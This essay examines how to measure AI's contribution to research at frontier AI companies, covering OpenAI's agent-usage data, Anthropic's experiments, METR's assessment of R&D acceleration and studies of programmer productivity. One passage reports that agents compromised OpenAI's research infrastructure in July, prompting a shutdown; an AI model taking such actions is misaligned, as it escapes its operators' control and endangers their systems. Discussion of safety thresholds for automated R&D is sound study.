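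Independent evidence supports the rise in technical help. OpenAI reports that researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for support, and it knows of no other channel run by people where those questions have moved. If much of the agents' troubleshooting text were useless, researchers would presumably still be asking their colleagues.

The finding about planning is harder to interpret. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* tracks recent growth in OpenAI researchers' use of agents, valued at the prices customers pay. If the number of tokens grew at the same rate, a category with a constant share of tokens would also double roughly every month. Agents could therefore be doing far more planning than in January even if planning is still too small a share of the total to notice.

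A bigger limitation is that the classification covers only the agents' side of the work. Planning might be a small fraction of that work because people still do nearly all the planning, or just because it takes few words. Owen's interviewees said that high-level planning took relatively little dedicated time but was crucial to a project's productivity. Telling the two explanations apart would require data on how many hours people spend on planning and how often they follow an agent's plan.

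Weighting tasks by tokens can also greatly distort comparisons between tasks. Suppose an agent checks a training run every minute for 12 hours and writes 100 tokens each time. It produces 72,000 tokens, even if nothing goes wrong. Another agent uses 1,000 tokens to rank ten proposed experiments, and its ranking determines how the company uses its chips for the next month. Weighted by tokens, the monitoring counts 72 times as much as the ranking.

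Failed work also counts in full. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18 its agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for running and serving models. If every attempt used the same number of tokens, a million tokens of monitoring would include about three times as many unaided successes as a million tokens of writing serving code. Owen's interviewees expected monitoring to be among the easier tasks, which is consistent with its higher success rate. Agents write much of the other code at AI companies, so the low rate for serving code suggests that "coding" is too broad a category.

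Token counts also change quickly for reasons unrelated to the mix of work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, while the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many. In a token-weighted average, the researcher's weight relative to the legal employee's would have nearly quadrupled in seven months, though their relative working hours surely changed much less. Weighting by the tokens' dollar value has a similar problem. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September. OpenAI said such an increase could reflect more activity, a switch to more expensive models, or changes in how the models and the software around them behave.

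### How OpenAI's researchers spend their time

Staff time is a better weight for many purposes. OpenAI's follow-up report of November 18, 2026 included a section on how its researchers allocate their time, which classified their contributions by research area and expressed them in workweeks. According to EconoTimes, contributions to safety and alignment (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) rose by 77% from January through September, the largest absolute rise of any area OpenAI tracked. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face security incident in July, which led the company to pause some of its reinforcement learning.

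This shows a change in the mix of work that a figure for AI's share would miss. The 77% increase in safety contributions does not show that safety's share of research time rose. If contributions to all areas together had also grown by 77%, safety's share would be the same. OpenAI describes the tally as a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, not a full count of their hours.

The tally can't provide the human figures missing from the token data either, because it sorts people's effort by research area, while the September classification sorts agents' output by type of task. Even if both used the same unit, nobody could use them to calculate how much of OpenAI's safety work or planning is done by agents. That would require the company to classify people's time and agents' work by the same categories.

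OpenAI also asked researchers how much of their team's resources they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. The median answer was 30% of computing power, or 40% of headcount. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that 60 people with agents are worth about 100 without them, an uplift of roughly 1.7. These answers are rough, and people may be reluctant to trade away their colleagues. But the question has an advantage over asking for a speed-up directly, because researchers have to compare agents with resources whose value they already know.

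### Breakdowns in Chan and colleagues' metrics

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics that together use all four divisions. Several would be easy to collect, but the full set would leave parts of the engineer's day unmeasured.

Chan and colleagues want a headcount of AI researchers by team, such as pretraining or trust and safety, along with their seniority and the spread of their performance. The engineer would count under infrastructure, whatever she worked on. The count leaves out people who build products on top of existing models. HR departments already hold most of this information. A shrinking pretraining team could mean that AI is doing more of its work, but the company might equally have changed its strategy or run short of money. Headcount might even rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable while AI can do most but not all of a job.

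The proposed categories for computing power are pretraining, mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training), post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. Internal inference means running models for the company's own use, including its coding agents. If it grows relative to external deployment, that could be a sign of automation, because customer growth alone would not explain it. But this list mixes stages with activities. The computing power used by the engineer's agent counts as internal inference, even though the agent was repairing a pretraining run, so a company could devote most of its agents to pretraining without this showing in the pretraining figure.

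Chan and colleagues suggest using one automatic classifier to label jobs on the cluster and another to label the logs of internal agents and chats. If the second classifier also recorded the workstream for each session, it would close much of this gap. They rate the metric's commercial sensitivity as high, since rivals could learn from it how much computing power a company has and how productively it does research. Many frontier companies stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024.

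Their staff survey divides the work by both task and team. For each type of task, such as coding and debugging, data analysis or reviewing AI's output, researchers would estimate their percentage speed-up and the hours AI saves them each week. Comparing teams' answers would show where AI helps most. However, the survey could miss the most important case, complete automation, because researchers may stop thinking of a task as part of their job once AI has taken it over, and so report no gain from it. A fixed list of tasks would help, as long as it still included those that nobody does by hand any more.

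Another metric would use software to record how researchers spend their time, possibly with an AI system classifying what is on their screens. Some categories would cover ordinary research activities, such as running and monitoring experiments or analysing results, and others would cover work with AI, such as directing coding assistants and reviewing their output. A shift in time from the first group to the second would be strong evidence of automation. But the engineer's four hours with the agent belong in both groups. If the software files them only under directing an assistant, the company loses the information that she was repairing a training run. The software would need to label each hour with both the task and how she did it. It would also miss any thinking she did away from her computer.

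The simplest division by resource is what economists call the capital share, which here means the percentage of research spending that goes on computing power. A company that spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on other research costs has a capital share of 80%. Companies could calculate this from their existing accounts. The figure should rise as AI takes over work from people, but it also rises when chips become more expensive or the company pays for a larger training run. It also doesn't show which work AI has taken over.

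### Workstreams and tasks together

Combining workstreams with types of task avoids many of these problems. The grid below uses invented numbers for a hypothetical company that gives its agents 100 tasks of each kind in three workstreams and counts how many they finish without human help. Each of the three columns combines two of Epoch AI's six phases.

| Workstream | Decide and design | Build and run | Analyse and communicate | All tasks |
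|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5% | 85% | 30% | 40% |
| Post-training | 20% | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| Evaluation and safety | 35% | 55% | 30% | 40% |
| All three | 20% | 70% | 30% | 40% |

A report by workstream would show only the last column, where agents finish 40% of the tasks in every workstream, so the workstreams would look alike. A report by task would show only the bottom row, which correctly indicates that agents are weakest at deciding and designing. It would leave out that they finish seven times as many of these tasks in evaluation and safety as in pretraining.

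Now suppose the agents get better at choosing and designing pretraining experiments, and their success rate there rises from 5% to 50%. The report by workstream shows pretraining rising from 40% to 55%, but better analysis of pretraining results could produce the same increase. The report by task shows deciding and designing rising from 20% to 35%, but that increase could also come from improvement in evaluation and safety. The difference matters to anyone worried about AI systems steering the development of their successors.

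Publishing both the last column and the bottom row would make the cause fairly clear, because the only totals to change would be those for pretraining and for deciding and designing. The cause would not be certain, since changes elsewhere in the grid could cancel out. With five workstreams and Epoch AI's six phases, this would mean publishing 11 totals instead of all 30 cells. A grid of five workstreams and sixty tasks would have 300 cells, many of them nearly empty.

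Unlike adding workstreams, adding types of task to a survey also doesn't reduce the number of respondents per group. If 26 people on pretraining each answer six questions, one for each phase, every question still gets 26 answers. But the survey gets longer, and Chan and colleagues already expect keeping up response rates to be the main difficulty.

The grid still doesn't show resources unless the company puts more than one number in each cell. Staff hours and agent hours would be the most useful pair, because OpenAI's token data doesn't include staff time. The engineer's four hours restoring the run would then appear in the cell for pretraining and "run", next to the hours her agent spent on the same job.

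## Pretraining and post-training research

Pretraining and post-training give a model most of its abilities, so AI's contribution to this research matters more for the pace of AI progress than its contribution to product code. AI is already very good at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified, but much less reliable at choosing which experiment to run. Most published evidence covers AI research in general, and the little that concerns pretraining or post-training alone is mostly anecdotal.

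### Carrying out a specified experiment

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives that model code that trains a small AI model, with instructions to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

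Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not carry over to real training. Engineers at frontier companies have already spent years making their training code efficient, so a 52-fold speed-up is probably no longer possible there. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all start from the same code. The comparison with a human is weaker, since Anthropic gives a time for the researcher but not for Claude. The test also isn't specific to pretraining or post-training, since both need fast training code, and at many companies infrastructure engineers would write it.

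Some similar tests do belong to one workstream. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several in its survey of the field. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model from scratch as quickly as possible, is a small-scale test of pretraining, and the company Prime Intellect reports that its agents beat its human baseline. PostTrainBench tests post-training by giving agents a fixed amount of time to train small language models to do better on question-answering tests. In both cases a program computes the score, so an agent can keep every change that raises it and discard the rest. This makes scoring easy and objective, but it also means that somebody has already decided what counts as an improvement.

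According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI used real work to estimate how often its agents finish delegated research tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These are percentages of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so the 46% does not apply to research as a whole. Researchers presumably keep much of the work they expect agents to get wrong. OpenAI also acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement could come from better choices about what to delegate. The effect could be large, because success rates vary widely between types of task. Suppose researchers delegated only two kinds of work: monitoring training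 runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and writing code for running and serving models, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring went from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from about 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

OpenAI's method of judging success may also favour work that is easy to check. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It is usually clear whether an agent has fixed a bug, but often unclear whether it has succeeded in analysing why one training recipe beats another. If OpenAI drops many tasks like the latter, the published rates will reflect engineering more than research. OpenAI also divides the results by task length, not training stage, so the 46% could combine very different rates for pretraining and post-training.

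At least one public claim concerns post-training alone. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card does not mention this contribution. Even if the account is accurate, we can't estimate how often agents succeed at post-training from one success that a company chose to announce.

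### Choosing which experiment to run

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can make better decisions than researchers in the middle of an investigation. It looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments when a researcher pursued a direction that took the session off course. It then gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. The judge preferred the proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026.

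The researcher made a poor choice in every one of these moments, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This is reassuring because the judge is also a Claude model, and if it simply favoured other Claudes, it would have preferred them in both sets. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time when the researcher is going wrong and 20% of the time otherwise, it would have the better idea in most cases only if researchers went wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions. If they go wrong in one decision out of ten, it would have the better idea about 24% of the time.

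The improvement between the two models is probably real, though the sample is small. The rise was 13 points, and the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 12 points if each model had been tested on a separate set of 129 moments. The real margin is probably a bit smaller, because both models faced the same moments. Anthropic does not divide the moments by workstream. A crashing training run could belong to pretraining or post-training, and diagnosing the crash is closer to infrastructure work than to either.

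These are also small decisions, such as what to check next in a debugging session, rather than which idea deserves a month on the cluster. Kirgis and colleagues tested larger choices with a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so agents could not look up the answers. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with GPU credits, web access, $3,000 of AI usage and six days to write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had already spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

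One agent's paper scored 2 and the other's scored 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing GPU machines, and the only technical obstacle they could not overcome was a bug in the software that ran the agents, so engineering was not the reason for the low scores. Before the results came in, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

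The agents failed mainly because of poor judgement. They began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, then abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The agents regularly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than rethinking the approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI usage budget unspent.

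The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders later complained about, but buried the serious ones among minor points. Kirgis and colleagues think this may be a sign that models can recognise weak research better than they can produce strong research. If so, developers could use AI reviews as a training signal to improve models' research ability quickly. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers can tell good research from bad or would have rejected any paper.

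Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that they were specific to Claude or the software around it. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Neither was about making models more capable, although the agent's experiments on personas involved fine-tuning small models, which is a post-training technique. The results are evidence about open-ended AI research in general, and nobody has published a shadow evaluation of a frontier company's pretraining or post-training questions.

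The same gap between competence and judgement appears when agents pick the question themselves. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models each reviewed five papers by autonomous research agents twice. The average scores were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought the main answer was partly predictable from the study's design. Since the reviewers were also AI models, this is weaker evidence than the authors' grades in the shadow evaluations.

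METR found a similar pattern across a larger set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests of public models on November 20. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete half the time. According to Anthropic, it has recently doubled roughly every four months. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

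Neither task involves pretraining or post-training, but the weakness could plausibly extend to both kinds of research. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined and may take months to confirm. Models would then improve more slowly at choosing experiments in every workstream, however well they run them.

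The most direct evidence on pretraining ideas points the other way. The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November report credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex had helped to generate key pretraining insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. The interviewees also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". "Helped to generate" could cover anything from suggesting the decisive idea to running the analysis that led someone to it. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than either model in the shadow evaluations, and the gap in judgement may have narrowed since those evaluations.

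How much the gap matters depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that in between researchers mostly make incremental progress by scaling something up, fixing what breaks and trying again. If so, agents that run experiments well but choose them badly could still speed up pretraining and post-training a great deal, with a few people setting the direction. If progress depends more on rare good choices, faster execution will mostly produce more experiments that were not worth running. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development is open-ended research and how much is improving a well-specified score.

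### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If most of the research is incremental and AI does much of it, finished models should be improving faster. METR looked for this speed-up in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the team saw performance data for unreleased models and staff survey results, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

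METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI usage for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared the index's growth rate before and after October 2025.

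| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | about 1.3 to 3 times |

The main estimate means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two years at the old pace. The last row is METR's overall judgement, not a statistical result, although *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents it as a confidence interval.

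The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with the claim of a doubling. METR offers two explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic's models also now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure.

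METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If we take the 1.9 at face value and apply the 80% to the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but this doesn't answer Tadepalli's objection, which concerned the computing power that researchers use for experiments. The 1.9 measurement has a wide margin of error, and outsiders can't check METR's expert judgement of 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

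METR gives no separate figures for pretraining and post-training, either for the acceleration or for AI's part in it. Its main measure is an index based on the scores of finished models, which cannot separate the two because better filters for pretraining data and better reinforcement learning tasks can both raise the same score. METR does report that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, which is the closest it comes to a finding about one kind of work. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", which suggest that such contributions could come soon. The overall pace may therefore have nearly doubled while people still lead the most important work, as one would expect if AI has mainly sped up execution.

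Some of the acceleration may come from post-training. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that part of the recent speed-up happened because progress became easier to make, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. METR's published figures can neither confirm nor refute this interpretation of the trend. It would fit with the measure's use of well-specified tasks, though, since reinforcement learning improves performance most on those tasks.

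The exact size of the acceleration matters because a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic will reach the threshold when its progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the change is plausibly due to AI. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read a private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

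In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. With a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the true value could be above or below 2. A threshold for the overall pace also doesn't show which part of the research AI has sped up. A company that crossed it through faster post-training might need different safeguards from one whose agents had begun to choose its pretraining experiments.

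### What researchers report about themselves

A staff survey could measure pretraining and post-training separately, which the index can't do, because researchers in each area can answer for their own work. Anthropic's early surveys were too crude for that. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, citing as part of its evidence a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

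METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and noted that answers to such surveys tend to be unreliable. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". If this was the survey in the Opus 4.6 system card, which had fewer than 20 respondents, each answer accounted for more than 5 percentage points.

Coarse questions are a problem even in a large sample. If a survey asks only whether the model could replace a junior researcher, a post-training researcher who has handed over nine tenths of her coding might answer no, and so might a pretraining researcher who uses the model only to tidy up his plots. Their answers would be identical even though AI has changed her job far more than his. METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's whole argument, which it said did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research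 before fully automating it. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed response options.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations. Much of Anthropic's other evidence was not public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this evidence included internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

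These criticisms concern the February report, not the March poll of 130 research staff, whose median answer was a 4-fold gain in output. The larger sample removes one of METR's objections, but the respondents still had to imagine how much they would have produced without AI. According to Redwood Research, a real 4-fold gain across all of a researcher's work would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including their meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood considers that very unlikely. A researcher could honestly report 4 times as much output because she produces far more code and plots, even though she decides what to try next no faster than before.

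### Computing power and long training runs

There is a good argument that AI speeds up pretraining research less than post-training research, but the published measurements do not separate the two. Pretraining is usually the largest stage, so its experiments tend to need more computing power and more time. An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but researchers still have to wait for it to run.

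In a hypothetical example, preparing and analysing an experiment takes a researcher three days in either workstream, and the experiment itself runs for twelve days in pretraining and one day in post-training. If AI makes the researcher's part ten times faster, the pretraining experiment takes 12.3 days instead of 15, which is only 1.2 times as fast. The post-training experiment takes 1.3 days instead of 4, which is about 3 times as fast. In general, the same speedup in researchers' work has a smaller overall effect in the workstream where waiting for experiments takes up a larger share of the time.

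Real research leaves more room for AI to help than the example does. Researchers can run several experiments at once and test pretraining ideas on small models that train in hours. AI can also shorten the run itself. If it doubled the speed of the training code in the example, the pretraining experiment would take 6.3 days, 2.4 times as fast as before. The speed-up test is therefore relevant to pretraining, even though the 52-fold figure does not carry over. Pretraining success can also be measured quickly by how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and agents do best when they have a clear score to improve. Reinforcement learning for a frontier model can also require long and expensive runs, so the difference between the two workstreams may be smaller than in the example.

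Small experiments are less useful if the best ideas work only at large scale. Davidson raises the possibility of "scale-dependent" algorithms, whose benefits appear only when developers train with much more computing power. Agents could then test thousands of ideas on small models and still miss the ones that matter, or recommend ideas that stop working in the full run. The problem would probably be worst in pretraining, where a full-scale test costs the most. The ability to judge which small results to trust would then be especially valuable, but current agents seem to be weak at this.

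The measurements so far do not show that a shortage of computing power has stopped the acceleration. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson concludes that a roughly twofold speed-up from more research labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, though he thinks computing power could still become a limit later. But an overall speed-up can't rule out a bottleneck in one workstream, because post-training could have sped up while a shortage of chips held back pretraining.

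OpenAI's data has the same limitation. Experiments per active experimenter rose along with Codex use and reached a record in August 2026. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so the rise can't be attributed to the agents alone. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

A natural experiment in August showed that this computing power moves easily between projects. OpenAI placed security restrictions on its Astra model, and in the following week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. If computing power moves just as easily between pretraining and post-training, speeding up one could slow down the other, because the faster team would have more experiments ready to run and would compete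 with the other team for the same chips. Counting each workstream's experiments, and recording how much computing power they used and how long they waited for it, would show whether this is happening.

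## Infrastructure and product code

Infrastructure and product code probably make up most of the code at a frontier AI company. If so, they largely determine any figure based on lines of code, including Anthropic's 80%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published line counts by workstream, so this judgement rests on what the work involves. A pretraining experiment may change a few dozen lines in an existing training script, and researchers often throw that code away. A paid app built on the finished model needs code for accounts, payments and many kinds of phones and browsers, and the company has to maintain that code for years.

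Much of this work also suits agents because the correct result is clear and quick to check. After an agent fixes an export button, for example, an automatic test can confirm within seconds that the button works. A change to a pretraining recipe might need days of computing before anyone knows whether it helped. AI's share is therefore likely to be highest in the workstreams with the most lines of code, which pushes up the company-wide average.

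Agents succeed far more often at monitoring OpenAI's training runs than at writing code for running and serving models. Both are infrastructure work, so a single figure for infrastructure would hide this difference. One plausible reason for the difference is that serving code can pass every test and still slow down or fail under heavy customer traffic.

### The crashed training jobs

Anthropic's best example of infrastructure automation is still Claude's debugging of an upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster, and Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it found the faulty flag. Claude took two hours, which Anthropic compares with two to three days for a person. If those are eight-hour days, Claude was 8 to 12 times as fast.

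The human figure is an estimate, since nobody repeated the investigation without Claude. Anthropic also chose this case to illustrate its most open-ended coding tasks. In May 2026, about a quarter of Claude's sessions on those tasks did not clearly succeed without correction. The benefit to research is harder to estimate than the engineer's time. If the jobs would otherwise have stayed down for days, the faster diagnosis saved far more than one person's work. But engineers can often undo a bad upgrade and look for the cause later. If that was possible here, most of the jobs could have restarted without Claude's diagnosis.

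A count of merged lines would barely reflect this case, because fixing a faulty flag may take one line, while a new settings page in an app could add hundreds.

### Fewer questions for colleagues

OpenAI also has evidence that researchers ask colleagues for technical help less often. This evidence is broader because it covers many small problems instead of one dramatic incident. Posts to a support channel dropped, and several teams saw attendance at their office hours fall in 2026. One team stopped holding office hours so it could work on other improvements to its systems.

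The fall in posts may have causes other than agents. Researchers may now ask colleagues in private messages, which OpenAI's check of other support channels would not necessarily detect. OpenAI counted only top-level posts, so a thread with ten questions counts as one post. The infrastructure may also have become more reliable, perhaps because engineers improved it without much help from agents.

A security incident makes the summer figures harder to interpret. On July 20 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the container service used for training. Reinforcement learning dropped sharply. Fewer training runs would normally reduce requests for help, but researchers also had to adapt to a restricted environment, which would normally increase them.

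Agents are still the most likely main cause of the fall in posts. Experiments per person reached a record in August, so researchers should have had more problems to ask about, yet attendance at office hours fell too. An Anthropic employee described a similar change at the company, saying that Claude is faster than asking a colleague but that each request is "a lost bid for human collaboration".

The number of posts shows who researchers turn to, though, not how quickly they get a working answer. A researcher who spends an afternoon following an agent's bad advice also posts no question. To measure the effect on research, OpenAI could publish how long technical problems block experiments and how that has changed since January.

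### The 800 API fixes

Anthropic's clearest product example comes from April 2026, when Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors in the company's API, the service through which customers' software uses Claude. The errors became a thousand times rarer. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, or about one working day per fix.

Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude, because finding other people's bugs is slow and engineers struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. Anthropic therefore did not save four years of salary. The gain is a more reliable API, which benefits customers directly. Researchers benefit only if their own agents and experiments depend on the same systems.

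AI also checks product code. Anthropic looked back at incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them.

### Programmers outside the AI companies

Product engineers at AI companies do much the same work as programmers elsewhere, whom researchers have studied in more detail. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software for businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

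The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. If developers had reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, it would have shrunk. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise.

AI probably accounts for only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers' output in the same months to account for company-wide changes. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain at the level of use in April 2026. Developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. Two stricter methods gave average gains after adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

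Much of the extra work fell on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The steady revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it would not reflect faults that nobody has noticed yet or code that will be hard to maintain.

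The most useful finding for AI companies is that a high share of AI-written code doesn't imply a very large gain in output, even in ordinary product work. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, but each developer produced only about twice as many pull requests as before.

Within the company, the gain was 44% in repositories (separate collections of code) created since 2022, but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones. Anthropic's code dates from 2021 at the earliest, so most of it is probably in the newer group. But newer repositories at the company studied also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of age from that of technology.

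The study is weaker evidence of the size of the gain at AI companies, which use AI much more heavily. In April 2026, the average developer in the study used $856 of Claude Code. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $856 of AI every two days, at customer prices. Some staff at AI companies also have stronger models than their customers can buy.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined how much of the extra code written with AI tools becomes finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

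| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Their model combines the output of each stage with the human effort needed at the next. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. If code and human effort count equally, one stage of such a model is:

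output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose code and human effort both start at 1, so output is also 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. If developers use the time they save on writing code to review more of it, output can rise further.

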